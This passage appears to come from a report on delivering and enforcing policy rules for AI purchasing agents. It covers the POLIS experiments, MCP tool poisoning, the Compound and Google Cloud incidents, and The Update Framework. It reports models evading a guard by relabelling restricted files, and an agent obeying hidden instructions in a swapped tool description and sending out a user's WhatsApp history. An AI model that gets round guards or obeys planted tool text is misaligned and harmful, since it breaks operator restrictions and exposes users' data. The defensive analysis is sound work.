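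The local guard also let agents try again after it blocked an action. It blocked at least one action in 32 episodes, and in 8 of those the agent later committed a violation. Letting an agent continue after a refusal helps it finish the work, but the guard has to apply the right rule to the second attempt too.

The provenance guard's result of zero violations was almost guaranteed by definition, because the guard checked actions against the same restriction that the study used to identify violations. The 22 failures under the local guard are more informative, because that guard was bound to have a gap but the models did not have to use it.

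### What the POLIS figures can support

The study deliberately built the fault into its scenarios and used short, highly structured tasks, so 22 out of 96 is not an estimate of how often such failures happen in real companies. DeepSeek accounted for 18 of the 22 violations, one in every relabelling episode where the internal route was worth less than the external one. Mistral Small 4 accounted for the other four. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini had none.

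Most of these models are small, but more expensive models showed the same weakness. In a further test of high-conflict cases, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got a violation past the local guard in 25% of episodes and Qwen3 235B in 16.7%. Far stronger models are now available, and they may be better at following the intended rule or better at finding a way around it. The model calls for the whole suite cost about $3, so repeating it with current models should be affordable.

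In the table, the detailed prompt produced no violations and the local guard produced 22, but Abdullah X cautions against any general ranking of prompts and guards. Planners under the detailed prompt were told that relabelling does not remove a restriction. Those under the local guard were told instead that the guard checked the visible policy, which may even have pointed them towards the gap. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of using a guard from the effect of giving the planner different information.

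Another experiment in the suite shows that merely seeing a limit can change what agents request. Four agents shared a pool of computing power, and software capped each request at 30 units. When the agents worked for the common good and could see the cap, 16 of 256 requests from agents that needed less than 30 units were for exactly 30, compared with only 2 when they could not see it. A short instruction to request only what they needed reduced the number to zero.

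The detailed prompt and the provenance guard both ended with 0 violations in 384 episodes. The planners never attempted a forbidden action under the prompt, but under the guard they attempted forbidden actions in 51 episodes, and the guard blocked every attempt. In 44 of those 51 episodes, the planner went on to complete the task within the rules.

The prompt works only as long as the model follows it. In a separate test with differently worded tasks, the violation rate rose to 1.7% under the detailed prompt but stayed at zero under the provenance guard. The prompt that added the file's original permission did worse than the one without it, which suggests that the effect of extra wording is hard to predict. POLIS did not test prompt injection.

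Even 0 violations in 384 tests is statistically compatible with a true rate of almost 1%. If the 200 purchasing agents made 2,000 payments a day in total, and every payment was as tempting as these tests, that rate could mean about 20 violations a day. A company would do well to use both a clear prompt to prevent most bad attempts and a guard to stop the rest.

### Which events may change a permission

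Tornado Cash needed to tie each approval to the exact code that members had examined. POLIS adds the requirement that, after that approval, a permission should change only through an event that the rules recognise, such as an approval by the right person. Any other change, including a translation, a summary or a new label, should leave the old permission in place.

Suppose the company requires a manager's approval for the first payment to any new supplier. Its invoice system marks invoices from these suppliers "new supplier", and the enforcement point checks for that mark. A purchasing agent copies an invoice into a standard payment form that has no field for the mark, so the payment goes through without a manager's approval. The agent may not have intended to avoid the rule.

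To prevent this, the enforcement point could work through these steps:

1. Find the original invoice from which the agent made the form.
2. Look up the restrictions that applied to it.
3. Search for an approval from an authorised manager that contains the hash of that invoice.
4. Block the payment if there is no such approval, whatever the form says.

The first step is harder in practice than in POLIS, where the software kept a perfect record of every file's origin. A real agent can read a confidential document and type its contents into a new message without creating any link between the two. The company could apply the document's restrictions to everything the agent writes after reading it. That is safer, but it would block harmless work, and staff would need a quick way to have restrictions lifted. For payments, a simpler option is for the enforcement point to look up the supplier in the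 company's own records and ignore the agent's form.

### Tools that change after approval

Agents face the Tornado Cash problem more directly when they use tools from outside suppliers. Many agents connect to such tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard under which a separate program, called a server, sends the agent a list of tools with a written description of each. The model reads these descriptions to decide when and how to use the tools. A user may approve a tool once, and the server can later change its description but keep the same name.

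The security company Invariant Labs demonstrated this in April 2025, in *WhatsApp MCP Exploited*. It connected an agent to a server for the user's WhatsApp messages and to a second server that the researchers controlled. The second server offered a harmless tool that supplied a random fact of the day. After the user approved the tool, the server replaced the tool's description with one containing hidden instructions for using the WhatsApp tool. The agent followed them and sent the user's message history to a number representing the attacker's.

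Like the DAO's members, the user had approved a name whose contents someone else could replace. The new description caused harm just by being read, much as a planted instruction file does. It affected a different tool, which the user had good reason to trust.

The agent program can prevent the switch by storing a hash of the tool's name, full description and list of inputs when the user approves it. If any of them changes, the program withholds the new description from the model until the user has seen the differences and approved them.

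This check has the same limit as the hash of a proxy, because a server can keep a tool's description and change what the tool does. If the tool runs on the company's own machines, the company can also record a hash of the program. It cannot do that for a tool on somebody else's server, so it should limit what such a tool can affect, for example by not connecting a stranger's fact-of-the-day tool to an agent that reads private messages.

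Unattended agents also have no user to ask. If a supplier changed the description of a currency converter that all 200 purchasing agents used, the company could have one person review the change and then publish the new hash through the policy feed. Until then, the agents would not use the converter and would hold any foreign-currency invoices.

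## Compound and Google Cloud: undoing a faulty rule change

Even a policy feed that is well protected against attackers can send out a bad rule, because the people authorized to write rules make mistakes. In September 2021, members of Compound, a lending service on Ethereum, voted unanimously for an update that wrongly paid out tokens worth tens of millions of dollars. Correcting it took nine days. In June 2025, Google added a policy with blank fields to the system that checks requests to its cloud services. The policy reached every region within seconds and crashed the checking software worldwide.

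### A repair that caused a new error

Compound rewards people who lend or borrow through it with its own token, COMP, which also carries votes. Until September 2021, each of its markets paid COMP to lenders and borrowers at the same rate. In some markets the reward for borrowing was higher than the interest, so people were in effect paid to borrow. Proposal 62, which Loewen describes in *Split COMP rewards distribution and bug fixes*, let members set the two rates separately. It also fixed three bugs in how Compound calculated rewards.

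One of those repairs introduced the error. Each market has a counter, *m*, that rises as the market earns rewards. When Compound credits a user, it saves the counter's current value as *u*. If the user's balance is *b*, the next reward is

(*m* − *u*) × *b*

Counters begin at a fixed value, *s*, which was 10³⁶ in the program but is simplified to 100 here. Some markets had paid no rewards, and their counters had stayed at 0. This would have caused a fault if members had later switched rewards on, so Proposal 62 raised these counters to *s*.

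BlockSec's *The Compound Security Incident Caused by a Bugfix* (2021) explains what happened next. People who had deposited earlier still had a *u* of 0. The program was supposed to raise it to *s* first, which would have made their reward (100 − 100) × *b*, or nothing. But it did this only if *m* was greater than *s*, and in six markets *m* equaled *s*, so it credited the earlier depositors there with 100 × *b*. One of them received about 4,467 COMP, worth some $1.3 million, in a single transaction.

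A developer quoted in Rekt's *Overcompensated* pointed out that the program should have tested for "greater than or equal to". The update had run on a test network for nearly a month, and Compound Labs, the company that originally built the service, had reviewed it. The tests could have revealed the error only if they included an old deposit in one of the six markets, so presumably they didn't include one.

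### Nine days with the wrong rule

The update took effect on September 29, and by about 22:20 Universal Time some users could claim rewards they had not earned. The contract that paid the rewards held about 280,000 COMP. Robert Leshner, the founder of Compound Labs, said there were "no admin controls or community tools" to stop the payments, according to FXStreet's *DeFi money market Compound overpays millions in COMP rewards in possible exploit* (2021).

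Any change to the program needed a new proposal, and Compound's documentation sets out two days of review, three days of voting and a two-day timelock for each. Compound's emergency guardian could pause deposits, borrowing, transfers and liquidations (forced sales of borrowers' collateral), but not reward payments. Compound Labs removed the claim option from its website, but users called the contract directly, as *When is a DAO Decentralized?* (2023) recounts.

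Within hours, a member submitted Proposal 63, which would have switched rewards off until a proper fix was ready. Rekt reported that only about $250,000 was left in the contract by then. But the contract also received tokens from Compound's main reserve. On October 3, Leshner announced that another 202,472.5 COMP had gone in, bringing the total to about $160 million, according to Bloomberg's *DeFi Platform’s Mistaken Token Giveaway Climbs to $160 Million*. A quick way to stop payments would probably have come too late for most of the first 280,000 tokens, but it could have protected the second batch.

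Proposal 63 passed, but its author cancelled it on October 6 because it would have broken other services that claimed COMP automatically for their customers. Proposal 64 corrected the calculation without breaking those services and took effect on October 8. A repair therefore took at least seven days, counted from when somebody had written one that other members could accept.

Meanwhile, Leshner asked users to return the tokens and keep 10% as a reward. Otherwise, he wrote, the payments would be reported to the US tax authority as income. Several users were furious. One replied that they had been about to return the money but would now keep all of it (Morris, 2021, *Compound protocol bug accidentally sends $90 million to users*). Within two hours, Leshner called his message "bone-headed".

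The appeal still did some good. Compound Digest's *Compound Treasury Updates, COMP Bug Fix, Dynamic Risk Parameters* (2021) reports that, as of October 14, users had returned 163,000 COMP, about 200,000 were still missing, and 130,000 had never left the contract. Users had therefore returned roughly 45% of what they had taken.

### Blank fields at Google

Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reproduces Google's incident report. The system that failed, Service Control, decides whether each request to Google's cloud services is authorised and within the customer's quota (the amount of a service the customer may use). Each region has its own copy of Service Control, which reads policies from a regional database. Because quotas apply worldwide, Google copies policy changes between these databases almost instantly.

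On May 29, Google added a new quota check to Service Control and released the code one region at a time. The faulty part would run only when a certain kind of policy change arrived, and none did during the release, so every region passed with that part untested. Compound's month on a test network had also lacked the data that would trigger its own fault.

That policy change, made on June 12 at about 10:45 a.m. Pacific time, contained fields that were blank by mistake. The new code could not handle blank fields, so Service Control crashed. Each time it restarted, it read the same policy and crashed again.

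Google's engineers began work within 2 minutes and found the cause within 10. They had prepared a "red button" for switching off the new check. The button was ready to send after about 25 minutes and in place everywhere within 40. Even with this fast response, the repair took much longer to spread than the error, which had taken only seconds.

Smaller regions recovered first. In us-central1, one of the largest, Service Control took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes to recover fully, and other products took longer. According to CRN's *Google Cloud, Cloudflare Apologize For Massive Outage*, Google's official end time was 6:18 p.m., about seven and a half hours after the start.

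The outage also affected the tools for reporting it. Google's status page ran on infrastructure that had failed, so its first notice appeared about an hour late. Some customers ran their own monitoring on Google Cloud and lost that too.

### Restarting everything at once

Recovery was slow in us-central1 because so many copies of Service Control restarted together that their combined requests overloaded the database they shared. Google had to limit how many could start at a time and send some of the traffic to other databases.

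The usual remedy is randomised exponential backoff. A program whose request fails waits a random time before trying again, and the longest possible wait doubles after each failure, for example from one second to two, four and eight. Suppose 10,000 programs restart together and the database can handle 500 requests a second. If they all send requests at once and retry a second after each failure, the database may never catch up. Spreading the requests at random over 32 seconds reduces the load to about 310 a second, which the database can handle. Service Control did not use randomised exponential backoff, and Google promised to check that all its systems do.

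Google also promised to copy data between regions in steps, with enough time to notice a problem, even where the business wants changes to apply everywhere at once. New code in critical programs will start switched off, so that Google can turn it on gradually. Google will divide Service Control into separate parts that fail open. Failing open is reasonable for quotas, because the worst result is usually that a customer exceeds its limit.

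### What a wrong limit costs

Suppose an author at the company with 200 purchasing agents means to re-enter the limit of $500 per payment but types $5,000, and somebody corrects the source 20 minutes later. In the worst case, on a busy day, each agent makes six payments an hour at the full $5,000, so every payment is $4,500 too high.

If the feed delivers changes instantly, all 200 agents follow the wrong limit for 20 minutes and make two payments each. Those 400 payments result in a total excess of $1.8 million.

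Slower delivery would not lower the total. Suppose each agent instead checks for new rules once an hour, and the checks are evenly spread. Only a third of the agents check during those 20 minutes, but each of them keeps the wrong limit for a full hour and makes six payments. The total is again 400 payments and $1.8 million, because slow delivery delays the correction as much as the mistake. Some agents are still overpaying nearly an hour after the source is corrected.

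| How agents receive changes | Agents affected | Time each follows the wrong limit | Bad payments | Excess paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instantly, all agents | 200 | 20 minutes | 400 | $1.8 million |
| Hourly checks | About 67 | 60 minutes | 400 | $1.8 million |
| Hourly checks, but corrections arrive instantly | About 67 | 10 minutes on average | About 67 | $300,000 |
| Instantly, 10 agents first | 10 | 20 minutes | 20 | $90,000 |

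The third row shows that slow delivery is useful if a correction can reach agents before the mistake it fixes. The staged release in the last row works even better. The company sends the new limit to ten agents and watches what they do before sending it to the other 190.

The $90,000 figure assumes that somebody still notices within 20 minutes, which may be optimistic because ten agents make far fewer strange payments than 200 do. If the finance department notices only after 400 bad payments, ten agents will take almost seven hours to make them, and the company will lose the same $1.8 million. So the company has to watch the first group more closely than the rest. For instance, it could set an alarm that goes off when an agent makes a larger payment than it has ever made before.

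The first group also needs to include agents that handle the cases the new rule affects. If only ten of the 200 agents pay foreign suppliers, and the mistake concerns foreign payments, a random group of ten will include none of them about 59% of the time. The company should choose the group deliberately or test the new rule on a copy of last month's invoices.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for a large share of the world's websites, adopted staged release for configuration changes after two outages. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) explains that in both cases a faulty configuration change reached its data centres within seconds. The company already released new software in stages, but not configuration changes. It had regarded the speed of those changes as an advantage, but concluded that it rarely needed such speed.

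By spring 2026 Cloudflare had built a system that releases most internal settings gradually, monitors the effect and reverses a bad change automatically, according to its second *Code Orange* post. Cloudflare's own security systems had also delayed repairs during the outages by blocking staff from the tools they needed. The company set up backup access for 18 important services, and more than 200 people practised using it in April 2026. A company that relies on rollback should practise it too, because otherwise it may discover during an emergency that the login page depends on the system that has failed.

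### What a delay buys

A timelock gives people a chance to find a mistake before it takes effect, whereas a staged release limits a mistake already in force. Compound adopted its timelock mainly to guard against hostile or unwelcome changes. Two days' public warning let users withdraw their money before a change they disliked took effect, a pattern OpenZeppelin (2019) calls "time-delayed, opt-out".

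In July 2024, a large investor known as Humpy tried to use Compound's votes against it by proposing to move 499,000 COMP, worth about $24 million, into a contract that Humpy's group controlled. Some of the votes came from 118,089 COMP that Humpy had borrowed through Compound, according to *On Exercising Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (2026). Members anticipated the proposal and warned about it on the forum, but it passed, and nobody had the power to veto it.

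The two sides settled. Blockworks' *Compound considers fee redistribution after $24M COMP truce* reports that Humpy agreed to give up the tokens and the vote, and that Compound considered a plan to share revenue with people who stake COMP. Members have since given a community multisig the power to cancel malicious proposals, according to cylon, PGov and RexShinka (2025).

A delay also holds up corrections, which can be expensive. Suppose the purchasing company had a one-day timelock on every change and nobody spotted the $5,000 error before it took effect. If the correction then waited through an eight-hour working day, 200 agents would make 9,600 bad payments and overspend by $43.2 million. This is an extreme case, since any sensible company would switch the agents off first, but Compound could not switch off its rewards.

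The length of the delay therefore matters. Extra time helps only while reviewers use it, but each added day before a correction does about as much harm as the last. Proposal 62 had already passed a month of tests, so Compound's members could presumably have read it for another month without finding the error.

Some services shorten the wait for routine changes only. A Compound proposal on Goverland would let three members of a five-member council put forward changes to market settings. Token holders would have three days to veto each change, and a one-day timelock would follow. This division is sensible as long as no dangerous change is treated as routine.

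### Restrictions now, permissions later

The usual compromise is to apply restrictions immediately and delay permissions. In the example, raising the limit to $5,000 would take effect after a day, but lowering it back to $500 would take effect immediately.

For payments, the estimated costs strongly support this. Suppose the author types $50 instead of $500, and the agents hold 400 payments for 20 minutes. At the earlier estimate of $2 per late payment, the mistake costs $800, compared with $1.8 million for the opposite mistake.

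However, a false restriction can do serious harm where the work is urgent. Google's blank policy granted no new permissions, but it still stopped customers around the world from using services they had paid for. Ventrata's customers, for example, had trouble with online orders and payments. The second of Cloudflare's outages, in December 2025, began when staff urgently changed a security tool to protect customers from a newly discovered flaw in React, a popular software library. For about 25 minutes, the change cut off 28% of the applications that Cloudflare served.

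Proposal 63 at Compound would have been a milder kind of false restriction. The committee that voted on behalf of Index Coop, which manages investment products, opposed it by three votes to one with one abstention. In Index Coop's *COMP-63 & COMP-64*, a participant explains that the majority opposed it because most of the exposed tokens were already gone and the damage to other services was hard to predict. This reasoning was sensible on October 1, but less so after another 202,000 tokens had entered the contract.

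It can also be hard to tell what counts as a restriction. Aave accepts wstETH, a token that represents staked ether, as collateral. To stop people from borrowing against an inflated price, Aave caps how quickly the token's reported value may grow, and calculates the cap from a past value and its date. On March 10, 2026, an automated program tried to update both. Another safeguard limited increases in the past value to 3% every three days, so the program entered the new date but could not enter the full value for that date.

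The resulting cap was too low and pushed the reported price about 2.85% below the market. According to LlamaRisk's *Post-Mortem* (2026), this set off roughly $26.6 million in liquidations. Lowering the cap reduced what people could borrow, but it also allowed others to seize collateral from borrowers who had done nothing wrong. LlamaRisk argues that a trial run on a copy of the live blockchain would have exposed the error, which was in the program's first update. Two values that depend on each other should also change together or not at all.

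So it seems safer to let a restriction skip the wait only if it stops agents from doing something they can still do later. "Do not pay this supplier until further notice" could skip the wait, but "Cancel all orders with this supplier" should not, because the supplier may sell the goods to somebody else. Even a restriction that skips the wait could go to ten agents two minutes before the rest. A fraudster would gain little in those two minutes, and a mistake that crashed agents would affect only ten.

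Under the compromise, reinstating a supplier removed by mistake also has to wait a day, because it counts as granting a permission. The company could let any return to the previous version skip the wait, but then a fraudster with an administrator's account could immediately reinstate a supplier that the company had just removed for fraud. A narrower exception would let the manager who removed the supplier withdraw that decision within an hour.

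### The rule and the payments made under it

Restoring an old rule is usually easier than recovering payments made under the faulty one, but it can still be complicated. After the mistake in Proposal 62, a Compound member suggested a rollback mechanism that the community could trigger when an update went wrong. This would have saved days, but Proposal 62 had also reset counters and copied the reward rates to new places, so somebody would have had to make sure that the old program still worked with the changed data. It is best to test this before the update goes out.

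Restoring a rule can also cause new losses. In August 2022, a faulty update to Compound's price feeds froze its $800 million market for ether, although three teams had audited the code. The Block's *Protocol upgrade accidentally freezes ETH on Compound for 7 days* reports that users could add collateral and repay debts but could not borrow or withdraw. Undoing the update took the usual week. The Defiant's *Compound ETH Market Frozen Due to Upgrade Bug* warned that, because liquidations had stopped too, borrowers whose collateral had lost value during the freeze could lose it as soon as the market reopened. The company with the purchasing agents should therefore review the payments that have piled up before it lifts a mistaken block, and then release them gradually.

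For the wrongly paid COMP, members of Compound had drafted Proposal 65 by mid-October 2021. It treated each user according to how much they had already claimed. Suppose the program had wrongly credited someone with 100 COMP:

- If they still had 120 COMP unclaimed, the proposal would subtract 100 and leave them the 20 they had earned.
- If they had only 30 unclaimed, it would reduce this to zero and record that they owed 70.

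At that point, the record of debts had no further use, and Compound had no means of collecting them. The program could completely reverse a mistake as long as it still held the tokens. In Aave's 2026 case, by contrast, the liquidations stood and the 34 affected accounts were to receive compensation, according to The Block's *Aave suffers oracle glitch, triggering $26 million in unfair wstETH liquidations* (2026).

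After restoring the $500 limit, the purchasing company needs a list of the 400 bad payments. This is easy if each agent records which policy version it used for each payment. Otherwise, staff have to work out from the payment times which agents had received the faulty policy, and agents that check hourly may have received it at different times. The company can then cancel payments that have not left its account, ask the bank to recall others, and write to the remaining suppliers. Suppliers who hope for more orders are more likely to return overpayments than Compound's anonymous users were, especially if the letter does not start with a threat.

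The company could avoid most of this work by holding payments above the old limit for an hour during the first day after any increase in the limit. Suppliers would hardly notice the delay. All 400 bad payments would still be in the queue when somebody corrected the mistake after 20 minutes, and the company could cancel them.

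## The Update Framework: a design that expects keys to be stolen

A company that withdraws a faulty rule wants its agents to accept the earlier version from its managers but refuse the same file from an attacker. Software makers have long had this problem with updates. The Update Framework (TUF) is a public design for delivering updates safely even after an attacker has stolen some of the signing keys. It works the same way whatever the files contain, so it could also deliver policies. ENISA's *Technical Advisory on Secure Update Mechanisms* (2026), a draft from the European Union's cybersecurity agency, counts policy changes among the updates that need protection and recommends considering TUF or a similar design for higher-risk systems.

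The idea for The Update Framework (TUF) grew out of real break-ins. In August 2008, intruders reached systems that signed software for Red Hat and Fedora, two popular versions of the Linux operating system. At Red Hat, they got malicious packages signed, although special hardware apparently kept them from copying the key. Red Hat then had no secure way to make customers' machines stop trusting those packages. Fedora sent out a replacement key in a package signed with the old key, which the intruder might have held. Samuel, Mathewson and colleagues (2010), in *Survivable Key Compromise in Software Update Systems*, found that one stolen key could be fatal to any of the common update systems. They designed TUF to survive such a theft. According to TUF's own timeline, Python's main package library took its first practical steps towards using it in 2020.

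### Four roles

TUF divides the work of signing among four roles with separate keys. The company with 200 purchasing agents could assign them like this:

- The root role lists the keys that belong to every role, including its own. Five senior managers hold root keys, and any change to the list needs three of them.
- The targets role signs a list of the policy files, with the size and hash of each. The head of purchasing and a few colleagues hold these keys.
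- The snapshot role signs a list of the current version of every targets file. There can be several of these files, because the targets role can delegate.
- The timestamp role signs a short statement of which snapshot is the latest. A server does this automatically every few minutes.

The timestamp key has to be on a connected server, where an intruder can reach it, so TUF gives the timestamp role very little power. The specification forbids automated keys for any role that clients ultimately trust for the files they install. The managers would keep the root and targets keys on offline devices and take them out only to sign.

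Delegation lets the head of purchasing give a clerk a key that is valid only for the file of supplier addresses. If the clerk signs a new spending limit, the agents' machines reject it. Samuel and colleagues used delegation on a large scale in a prototype for Python's library, giving each of more than 8,000 packages its own role.

Samuel and colleagues treat the ability to get any file signed as equivalent to holding the key. If a server automatically signs whatever forty employees save, all forty effectively hold the targets key. TUF will not stop the clerk who adds a relative's firm.

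### How a machine checks an update

Each agent's machine starts with a root file that the company installed by a separate route. It then works through the files in a fixed order:

1. Root. If the machine has root file 3, the next one it accepts must be number 4. That file needs enough signatures from the keys listed in file 3 and also from those listed in file 4. The machine repeats this until it finds no newer file, then checks that the last one has not expired.
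2. Timestamp. The machine verifies the signature, checks that the version number is higher than the last one it accepted, and checks the expiry date. If the number is the same, there is nothing new and it stops.
3. Snapshot. This file must match the timestamp's description and carry a valid signature. No targets file may have disappeared from it or gone back to a lower version, and it must not have expired.
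4. Targets. The machine checks the version against the snapshot, then the signatures and the expiry date.
5. Policy. The machine downloads the policy file, up to the stated size, and compares its hash with the one in the targets file.

The enforcement point receives the policy only after every check passes. If a check fails, the machine discards the new file and reports the problem. TUF leaves the next decision to the software that uses it, so the company still has to choose whether its agents fail open or closed.

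### Old, missing and mismatched rules

The version numbers stop an attacker from replaying an old version. A machine that has accepted version 42 will refuse version 41, even if its signatures are genuine. But the machine has to keep a record that it reached 42. Tough, a TUF library documented on Docs.rs, keeps the latest files in a permanent folder for this purpose. An agent that starts on a fresh virtual machine for every task has no such record, so the company should store it somewhere that outlasts the agent.

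No design can force an update past an attacker who blocks the network, but expiry dates make the blockage visible. If the timestamp lasts an hour and the company removes a fraudulent supplier, an attacker can withhold the change for at most an hour before the agents' machines can detect a problem. (Codex's signed cache similarly used a half-hour limit.) Samuel and colleagues suggest short lifetimes for timestamps but several years for some root files, because frequent signing exposes the root keys. They also warn that an attacker who can set a machine's clock back may hide that a file has expired.

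Policies need one more check than software. A program usually keeps running after its update information expires, but an agent should not keep paying suppliers under a policy that may be out of date. The enforcement point should therefore check the timestamp's expiry before every payment. The update routine alone might miss an expired timestamp, because step 2 ends without an error when the version number is unchanged, before the routine reaches the expiry check. An attacker could exploit this by sending the same timestamp repeatedly. The Update Framework's specification says elsewhere that clients must never trust an expired file, but a programmer who follows only the list of steps could overlook that.

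The snapshot prevents an attacker from mixing old and new files. Suppose one department signs the supplier list and another signs a list of suppliers whose payments need a manager's approval. The company adds a new supplier to both lists on the same day. An attacker who delivers the new supplier list with the old approval list could get that supplier paid without approval, although both files are genuine and neither has expired. Under TUF, the machine would reject the old approval list because the snapshot names a newer version.

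A legitimate rollback restores an earlier policy file by listing it in a new, higher-numbered version of the targets file. Suppose version 41 of the targets file is good and version 42 contains a wrong limit. The managers sign version 43, which lists the hash of the same policy file that version 41 listed. The automated roles then sign a new snapshot and timestamp, and the agents accept version 43 because it is higher than 42. The policy file needs no editing, since the version number is in the targets file. The agents still reject the original version 41 if an attacker sends it.

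The managers should compare versions 41 and 42 before restoring the old file. If version 42 also removed a fraudulent supplier, the old file will bring that supplier back.

### What a thief can do with each key

Samuel and colleagues worked out what an attacker could do with different combinations of keys, assuming the attacker can also answer the machines' requests. The table uses the current names for the roles.

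| Keys the attacker holds | What the attacker can do |
|---|---|
| Timestamp | Hide new rules until another role's file expires |
| Timestamp and snapshot | Hide new rules for longer, and mix rules from different dates |
| Enough targets keys | Nothing yet |
| Enough targets keys, plus timestamp and snapshot | Issue any rule, until the root role replaces the keys |
| Enough root keys | Replace all the other keys and issue any rule |

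The third row is less reassuring if a server signs snapshots and timestamps automatically. A thief with the targets keys may then only have to upload a forged targets file through the normal route, and the server will add the other signatures. The company should therefore protect the targets keys as if they were enough for an attack on their own.

To replace a stolen key, the managers sign a new root file that leaves it out. Each machine follows the chain of root files from the one it has, so even a machine that has been off for a year can catch up. A thief who holds the old timestamp key and controls the network can hide the new root file only until one of the other files expires. If the thief has enough root keys, the company has to install a new root file on every machine by a route other than the feed.

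A thief with the timestamp and snapshot keys could also publish version 2,000,000,000, so that the company's real version 43 would look old to every machine even after the company replaced the stolen keys. TUF handles this by making each machine delete its stored timestamp and snapshot files when the root role replaces either key. The machine then restarts its count from the version the new keys have signed.

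### How many signatures to require

Suppose an attacker has a 5% chance per year of obtaining any one key, and the chances are independent. With *n* keys, the probability that the attacker gets at least *k* of them is the sum, for every *i* from *k* to *n*, of

C(*n*, *i*) × 0.05^*i* × 0.95^(*n* − *i*)

where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* keys from *n*. For 3 of 5, this is

10 × 0.05³ × 0.95² + 5 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95 + 0.05⁵ ≈ 0.12%

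Higher thresholds also make it harder to sign an urgent change. The last column of the table is based on an assumed 80% chance that the company can reach any one key holder within an hour.

| Signatures required | Attacker gets enough keys | Company can sign within an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 2 of 2 | 0.25% | 64% |
| 2 of 5 | 2.3% | 99.3% |
| 3 of 5 | 0.12% | 94.2% |
| 4 of 5 | 0.003% | 73.7% |

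On these figures, requiring 2 of 5 keys is only about twice as safe as using a single key, because a thief could use any of ten different pairs. Requiring 3 of 5 is far safer, and the company would be unable to make an urgent change only about one time in 17. Requiring 4 of 5 protects even better against theft, but the company would be unable to make an urgent change about a quarter of the time, perhaps while agents were paying a fraudster.

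The benefit of a fourth signature also depends heavily on whether the keys can be stolen together. If there is an added 1% chance that a single event exposes all five keys, such as a flaw in the signing program on every manager's laptop, the risk under 3 of 5 rises from 0.12% to about 1.1%. Requiring a fourth signature would lower it only to about 1.0%. Samuel and colleagues warn that keys stored together offer no more protection than one key. They recommend keeping keys on separate systems with different passwords and generating them with different software.

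Deception can remove the benefit completely, because all the managers see the same file. If one misleading file in twenty can fool all five managers, every threshold fails for 5% of such files. Drift's attackers got past a 2-of-5 multisig by deceiving two people, so the calculation for stolen keys is of little use for judging an attack like theirs.

Replacing the keys regularly helps against a patient thief who collects them one at a time. If the company changed all five every month, and each change shut the thief out, the annual risk with a 3-of-5 threshold would fall from 0.12% to about 0.001%. Malware that stays on a manager's laptop would defeat this by stealing the new key too. Monthly changes would also require using the root keys often, which is a good reason to replace the targets keys more often than the root keys.

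### What existing policy tools check

ENISA recommends that devices refuse old versions even when their signatures are valid. Open Policy Agent's signed bundles apparently don't meet this standard, because the documented checks cover neither version order nor expiry. A bundle can carry a revision label, but the label is just text, and in the documentation's example it is the hash of a source code change, which doesn't show whether one bundle is newer than another.

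The engine can also load several bundles for different parts of a policy. Each can have its own signature, but the documentation describes nothing like TUF's snapshot to ensure that the bundles belong together. Each bundle is limited to one signature, so the engine itself cannot require three managers to sign. A company could collect three approvals on a server that then signs the bundle, but a thief who controlled that server could sign a bundle without any approvals.

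Delta bundles can't be signed. They send only the changes to the data, which could include the supplier list. An empty list of changes deletes everything the engine holds in memory. That would stop payments if the policy relied on a list of approved suppliers, but it might allow payments to all banned suppliers if the policy relied on a list of those. Going by the documentation, an engine that requires signatures would reject any delta bundle, so companies probably have to choose between these quick updates and signed ones.

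Open Policy Agent lets programmers supply their own verification code, which could add version numbers, expiry dates and a threshold. The details of this code are easy to get wrong, so it seems safer to have an existing TUF client fetch each bundle and give it to the engine only after it passes all the checks.

Kubewarden, a policy engine for the software that runs large groups of servers, is closer to TUF in that several people can sign the same policy, as SUSE's *Secure supply chain* explains. One person can also sign a policy several times, so anyone who sets a threshold needs to count signers, not signatures. TUF requires clients to count each key only once.

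It is unclear whether anyone has used TUF to deliver rules to AI agents. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI describes using it for the settings that Claude Code and Codex fetch. The nearest uses are for other software. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, specifies TUF for releases of its Morphir developer tools and requires at least two root signatures on its official repository. But it requires only one targets signature, so thresholds give ordinary releases less protection.

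### Logs that anyone can check

Even with a high threshold, a thief might obtain enough keys to forge a policy without anyone noticing. An append-only log makes this harder to hide. It is a public list that the operator can add to, but whose existing entries the operator can't change or remove without leaving evidence. If enforcement points refuse any policy whose hash is not in the log, a thief has to publish the forged policy's hash before the policy can take effect.

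Such logs usually arrange their entries in a tree of hashes. For four entries *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, the operator calculates

*x* = hash(*a*, *b*)

*y* = hash(*c*, *d*)

*top* = hash(*x*, *y*)

and signs *top*. To prove that *c* is in the log, the operator supplies *d* and *x*. Anyone can then calculate *y* from *c* and *d*, and *top* from *x* and *y*. If the result matches the signed value, *c* was in the log when the operator signed it. For a log with a million entries, the proof needs only about 20 hashes. A similar proof shows that yesterday's log is the beginning of today's, with nothing altered.

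A dishonest operator could still keep two logs and show one to the agents and the other to the auditor, much as Kelp DAO's thieves showed false data to only one reader. Independent witnesses can prevent this. Each witness signs a new *top* only after checking that it extends the last one it signed, and the agents require signatures from several witnesses.

The purchasing company does not have to publish its rules, since the log holds only hashes. But an outsider could guess a short rule such as "limit: $500" by hashing likely amounts until one matched. Adding a long random number to the file before hashing it prevents this. Somebody also has to keep checking new log entries against the changes the managers signed.

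The agents must check that the log entry belongs to the policy they received. In 2026, Cosign, a widely used signing tool that Kubewarden's documentation also uses, turned out to accept an unrelated entry under some conditions. As Corgea's *Cosign verification accepts any valid Rekor entry under certain conditions* explains, a thief with somebody's signing key could attach any valid entry from the log, and the owner would then be unable to trace the forgery. Cosign's developers had fixed this flaw before, but brought it back when they reorganised the code. They have since added a test for it. (Cosign can fetch the keys it trusts from a TUF repository, so TUF already plays an indirect part in signing some policies.)

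### Combining rules so that they only narrow

A company can also limit the damage from a stolen key by requiring every payment to satisfy two separate policies. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, give exact rules for combining policies. Among other things, a policy in their system lists the tools an agent may use, the data it may see, its budget, whether a person must approve its actions, and the records it must keep. To combine two policies:

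- keep only the tools and data that both allow,
- take the smaller budget,
- require approval if either policy requires it,
- require every record that either policy requires.

Suppose the finance department allows payments to suppliers A, B and C up to $500. The purchasing department allows payments to B, C and D up to $800, with a manager's approval. An agent that must follow both rules may pay only B and C, up to $500, with a manager's approval.

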